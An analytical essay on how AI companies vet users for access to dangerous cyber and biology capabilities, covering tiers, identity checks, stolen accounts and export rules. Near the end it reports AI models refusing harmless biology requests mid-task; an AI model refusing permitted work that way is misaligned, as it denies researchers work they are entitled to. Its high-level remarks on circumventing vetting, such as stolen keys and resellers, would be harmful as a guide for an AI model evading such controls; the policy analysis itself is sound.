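AI companies rarely ask about citizenship directly in the schemes through which they release their most dangerous capabilities. Applicants prove who they are, often name an employer, and describe their work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why the company started one of these schemes. A request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to patch them or someone who wants to exploit them. Safeguards that judged only the request had been getting in the way of honest security work, so OpenAI began to consider the person as well.

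### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its cyber scheme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration tests and advanced vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it.

An individual must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and pass a check of their government ID. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the person's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The applicant also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that its holder is present. OpenAI has moved the deadline for existing members to get one from 1 September to 1 October 2026.

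OpenAI decides whom to admit based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. The last criterion concerns the benefit of admitting someone, not the danger, so in the earlier calculation it belongs to c, the loss from wrongly refusing a harmless person.

OpenAI requires more than a verified name for its strongest tools. Someone with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the person's organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

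People whom OpenAI turns down have little recourse. Support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants may get another attempt. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual accounts affected and told those users to apply again, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

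Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, and its Cyber Verification Program loosens those blocks for approved security professionals. Anthropic relaunched the program with three tiers in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The details below come from its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
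|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. A small testing firm without industry accreditation that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks on its staff. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

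Certificates show competence, so they help keep out beginners. They are weak evidence of good intentions, since among accounts Anthropic had banned, the more skilled users tended to pose more risk. A year-old company with real clients is harder to fake than a certificate, and its owners have a business to lose.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons the company might refuse an organisation, including the legal environment the organisation works in, the risk of diversion, and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. The last reason is the coercion argument for nationality tests, applied to organisations instead of people. Anthropic did not name any countries, so an applicant can't tell in advance how much its location will count against it.

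Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. The two companies weigh the same attribute differently. A police contractor, for example, has a lawful purpose and a traceable identity, but it may use the model for surveillance or pass its findings to an agency the AI company never vetted.

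In April 2026 Anthropic gave organisations invited to Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the company then invited about 150 more organisations.

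Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and telecom companies. An attack on any partner's code could do serious harm, so Anthropic selected them for how much the public would gain if they had the model. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it doesn't show that a large bank's employees are less likely to misuse it than a small bank's.

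### The biology schemes

OpenAI has separate schemes for biologists. The broadest, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, loosens the restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models for organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must name someone responsible for handling insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

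A stronger set of models, GPT-Rosalind, has its own approval process. The models' first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Organisations can get a Discovery tier for everyday work or, after a further review, a Research tier for frontier biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* also describes a plan open only to academic laboratories at US universities.

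Anthropic was slower to open up access to its models for biology. In 2025 it vetted some users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and how well it protected information, before lifting its output filters for them. In 2026 it built a programme for life scientists with the US government, and *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants. Anthropic says scientists can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

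Checking that a project fits the institution's mission would catch an applicant who claims to study wheat at a car company. It would do much less against the working biologists in Anthropic's misuse records, whose projects suited the institutes that employed them. OpenAI requires customers to monitor their own staff, which would also be weak protection if the institution itself is the danger.

### The attributes side by side

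The table covers the two cyber schemes and OpenAI's scheme for biology on its ordinary models.

| Attribute | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's biology scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID for individuals; an organisation-level review for companies | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie; business registration for organisations | Verifiable identity and authority to apply |
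| Credentials | The organisation's security capabilities | Certificates, published work or test reports for Red Team Access | No personal qualifications listed |
| Employer | Needed for Red | Needed for the upper two tiers | Needed |
| Stated purpose | Authorised defensive work | A description of the team's security work | Research that fits the institution's mission |
| Country | Some regions excluded | Legal environment and risk of forced access | No country rule listed |
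| Account security | Physical key for individuals | Multi-factor login; access keys that expire within seven days | Periodic reviews of who has access |
| Monitoring | Safeguards stay on in part | Stored data and human review of automatic flags, by default | Customer must report misuse within 24 hours |

These programmes could not easily carry out an order like the one of June 2026. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but driving licences usually do not show citizenship. It also checks the person who applies on behalf of an organisation, not everyone who uses the account. On its Team plan, approval automatically gives every member access. Anita Rao, the hypothetical engineer with ties to five countries, could use Defense Access through her Japanese employer without showing Anthropic a passport.

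### Approvals without refusals

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September 2026, reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Neither this announcement nor the two companies' guides to their cyber schemes give the number of applicants, refusals or approved users caught misusing the models. The guides also report no outcomes for appeals or repeat applications. The 2,000 could therefore be nearly all of the applicants or a small fraction of them.

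Even a spotless record would be weak evidence of good vetting in a programme this size. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would misuse a cyber model, as in the earlier example, and that a company picks 2,000 people by lottery. On average, 0.2 of them would be misusers, and there would be about an 82% chance of having none. A scheme with no vetting would therefore probably look as safe as one with excellent vetting.

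The companies could learn more from smaller breaches, which are common enough to count. If they published how often approved users tested a system without permission or shared a login, broken down by the kind of evidence those users had supplied when applying, outsiders could see whether a certificate or a year of trading history predicts fewer breaches.

### Prediction and accountability

An identity check can help a company guess who will misuse a model, and it can make a person answerable for what they do with it. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal duties, but it doesn't claim that a passport reveals a user's intentions.

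The identity check is a very weak predictor of misuse. Suppose 98% of harmless applicants pass, and 80% of misusers pass with their own or somebody else's documents. Among a million applicants with 100 misusers, the check would reject 20 misusers and about 20,000 harmless people. The rate of misusers would fall only from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 12,250 of those who pass. Many of the harmless people would fail for simple reasons such as blurry photos or expired documents, which Anthropic lists among the usual causes.

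The identity check is more useful after somebody has misbehaved. Suppose a company bans a misuser's account after ten days on average. Someone who wants to keep going for a year needs about 36 accounts. They could create these in an afternoon if each required only an email address, but if each required a different person's passport and selfie, they would have to recruit dozens of people. The company can also compare new applicants with the names it has banned, and the police can ask whose name was on the account.

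This benefit depends on detection. If the company never notices the misuse, the misuser needs only one identity for the whole year and the company never uses the name on file. Verification also makes it riskier to test who gets approved. Anthropic lets a refused applicant try again after seven days, which would suit a group looking for a member who can get approved, but each attempt gives the company a name.

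Accountability is least effective against the people who could do the most damage. A foreign intelligence service can supply as many real people with real documents as it needs, and its own government will not arrest them. A ban won't deter someone who wants only one answer. The two American bombers of 2025 died in their attacks, so the threat of arrest would have meant little to them.

### Borrowed, shared and stolen accounts

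Vetting users and deterring them with bans both fail when a thief takes over an account, as happened with the keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The company has vetted the customer rather than the thief, and the thief isn't penalised if caught because the ban is in the customer's name.

Stolen accounts can lead to more misuse than bad applicants. Consider a hypothetical programme with 20,000 approved accounts, where one holder in 10,000 is a misuser and criminals take over one account in 2,000 each year. In a year, it would have two misusers and ten stolen accounts, and perfect vetting would stop only the two misusers. Approved accounts are also more attractive targets than ordinary ones because their safeguards are looser.

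Identity proofing links a person to an account once, and a physical security key protects that link at each later login. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret credential cannot leave the device, so a criminal who has tricked someone out of a password still can't log in. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that this disrupts the trade in compromised accounts. Yubico sells such keys, but the reasoning is sound, because a credential that nobody can copy is harder to sell in bulk.

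Anthropic limits access keys to seven days, so a stolen key works for only a few days, unlike the one that thieves used for about three weeks. Thieves who are still inside the customer's network may be able to take the next key as well.

A security key does not stop a person from willingly lending an account. An employee might log in for a colleague, a friend or a paying stranger, and the login would look normal. Sharing makes vetting a weaker predictor of misuse, because nobody vetted the borrower, but some accountability remains because the holder knows they can be banned for it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore prohibit approved customers from passing access to outsiders without permission. OpenAI's biology terms also make the customer pay for third-party claims that result from breaking the terms.

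### Comparing the work with the application

Applicants can easily invent a purpose, so the one they state predicts little about misuse when they apply. It becomes more useful later, because the company can compare it with what they do.

Suppose that 1,000 people have access to a tool for authorised break-in tests, and five of them are misusers or thieves. Among these users, asking for help with moving through a network is not suspicious, because 200 of the 995 honest testers also do it. But the organisation has registered to test only its own systems, so targeting somebody else's network is a warning sign. If four of the five do this, and ten honest testers do it by mistake, the company has 14 people to examine, four of whom are dangerous.

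Vetting and monitoring help each other. Without a verified organisation, the company doesn't know which systems belong to the user. It also needs to see the requests, so Anthropic makes data retention a condition of joining, except for organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models. Those may be its most reputable customers, but a thief inside one of them would be harder to find. Anthropic is building a version in which automatic monitoring runs on data that the customer stores.

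### Foreign staff: the technology control plan

The June order affected customers and also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have managed foreign staff for decades with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS, the export control agency, looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

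Such a plan would include the graded vetting that Just Security proposes for AI laboratories. It would also include logging prompts and answers. A missile factory only has to log who opened which file, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

Screening employees is harder in California, where most of the leading laboratories are. If an outside firm investigates a candidate, state law requires the employer to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and send the laboratory only a recommendation.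 A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June order allows agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting.

The recommendation would be convenient for the laboratory, but a candidate who was wrongly refused would not know what the agency had found and might be unable to correct it. Applicants for security clearances can at least ask for a hearing.

### Contacts instead of nationality

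Section 126.18 of the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) is the arms-export rule that comes closest to a middle course. It mainly concerns foreign companies that already have permission to hold American defence technology. For example, a British company with this permission needs no new licence to give unclassified technical data to an employee who is an Indian citizen, if the employee has a clearance from the British government or the company has screened the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries.

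The rule treats contacts with the most restricted countries as a sign of diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

This test is better designed than a ban by citizenship because it can flag a British-born engineer with a paid post in a restricted country and clear an immigrant who has cut all ties. But nobody has shown how well it predicts diversion, and the spy databases can't be used to measure this because they lack figures for foreign contacts among loyal staff. The test also depends on the employer asking the right questions and the employee answering honestly.

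Nationality still decides many of the cases that need a licence. In 2024 the State Department's policy of refusing licences covered nationals of Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, and nationals of a further group of countries, including Russia, faced refusal with limited exceptions. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory therefore can't gain access to arms data through good conduct. The Commerce Department's rules for less sensitive technology are looser. Exceptions cover some nationals of partner countries, and others, including Chinese nationals, can apply for a licence.

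An AI laboratory also can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will count as arms data. Just Security's solution is to keep the affected employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons information and let them use the model for everything else. That would exclude far fewer people than the June order did, and from far less work. But it would keep some well-qualified biologists and chemists off the team that checks whether a model is dangerous.

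### Checking who rents the computers

A government can also control access at an earlier stage, through the companies that rent out computing power. A 2023 proposal for know-your-customer checks by compute providers would have the government set a threshold high enough to cover the training of the most advanced models and exempt smaller customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Because they run the machines, they could also cut a customer off at any time, which an exporter can't do with a chip it has already shipped.

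In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule of this type for American cloud companies. It would have required them to identify foreign customers by nationality or residence, then verify those customers' identities and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. American customers would not have faced the same identity check. To comply, the companies would have had to separate foreigners from Americans, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026.

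The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends on the customer company's country. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories could previously rent such chips abroad without importing any. The engineer's nationality doesn't matter, so the rule covers a German at a Chinese firm but not a Chinese citizen at a Japanese firm.

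When the danger is that a rival state's firms will train powerful models, a company's country is a more reasonable attribute to check than a person's citizenship. Only organisations with a great deal of money can train such models, so a threshold of significant computing power exempts students and small businesses and leaves a short list of customers whom a provider can examine closely.

Customers could get around the rule by renting through somebody else. Most of the accounts that Moonshot used to copy Claude's abilities seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. A data centre that checked only a tenant's registered address could be misled in the same way, so it would have to find out who owns and pays for the tenant, as banks do. The rule also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from querying an American model through a reseller, because that requires no rented chips.

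### Too exclusive, or too loose

Anthropic and OpenAI initially disagreed about how widely to give access. When Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its scheme. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic had judged its model too dangerous for wide release, which implies that a broader scheme would be too loose. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals, so the two approaches are now much closer.

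Biologists have the strongest complaint about exclusion. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its best public model wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development, because it passed questions on virology and toxicology to an older model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users had harmless requests blocked, sometimes mid-task. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for useful research.

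A verification scheme solves this only for those who can join it. A malaria laboratory at a university in Nairobi can't use the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, so its university would need a commercial agreement with OpenAI. A self-taught security researcher can get Anthropic's lowest tier but not the next one, however good their work is. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for poorly funded defenders, but applicants must still pass the same kind of review.

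Some proposals would restrict training data rather than users. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train models. These controls would make new models less dangerous and leave fewer users to vet, but they would not help with models that already have dangerous biological knowledge.

The schemes' rules give some reason to think their checks are loose at the lower end. A company applying for Defense Access attests to its security measures, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. There is no default limit on how many of the company's employees can then use the model, and on a Team plan nobody chooses which of them do. The applicant's government ID may be genuine, but the person who later asks for help with an attack may be someone whose name Anthropic has never seen.
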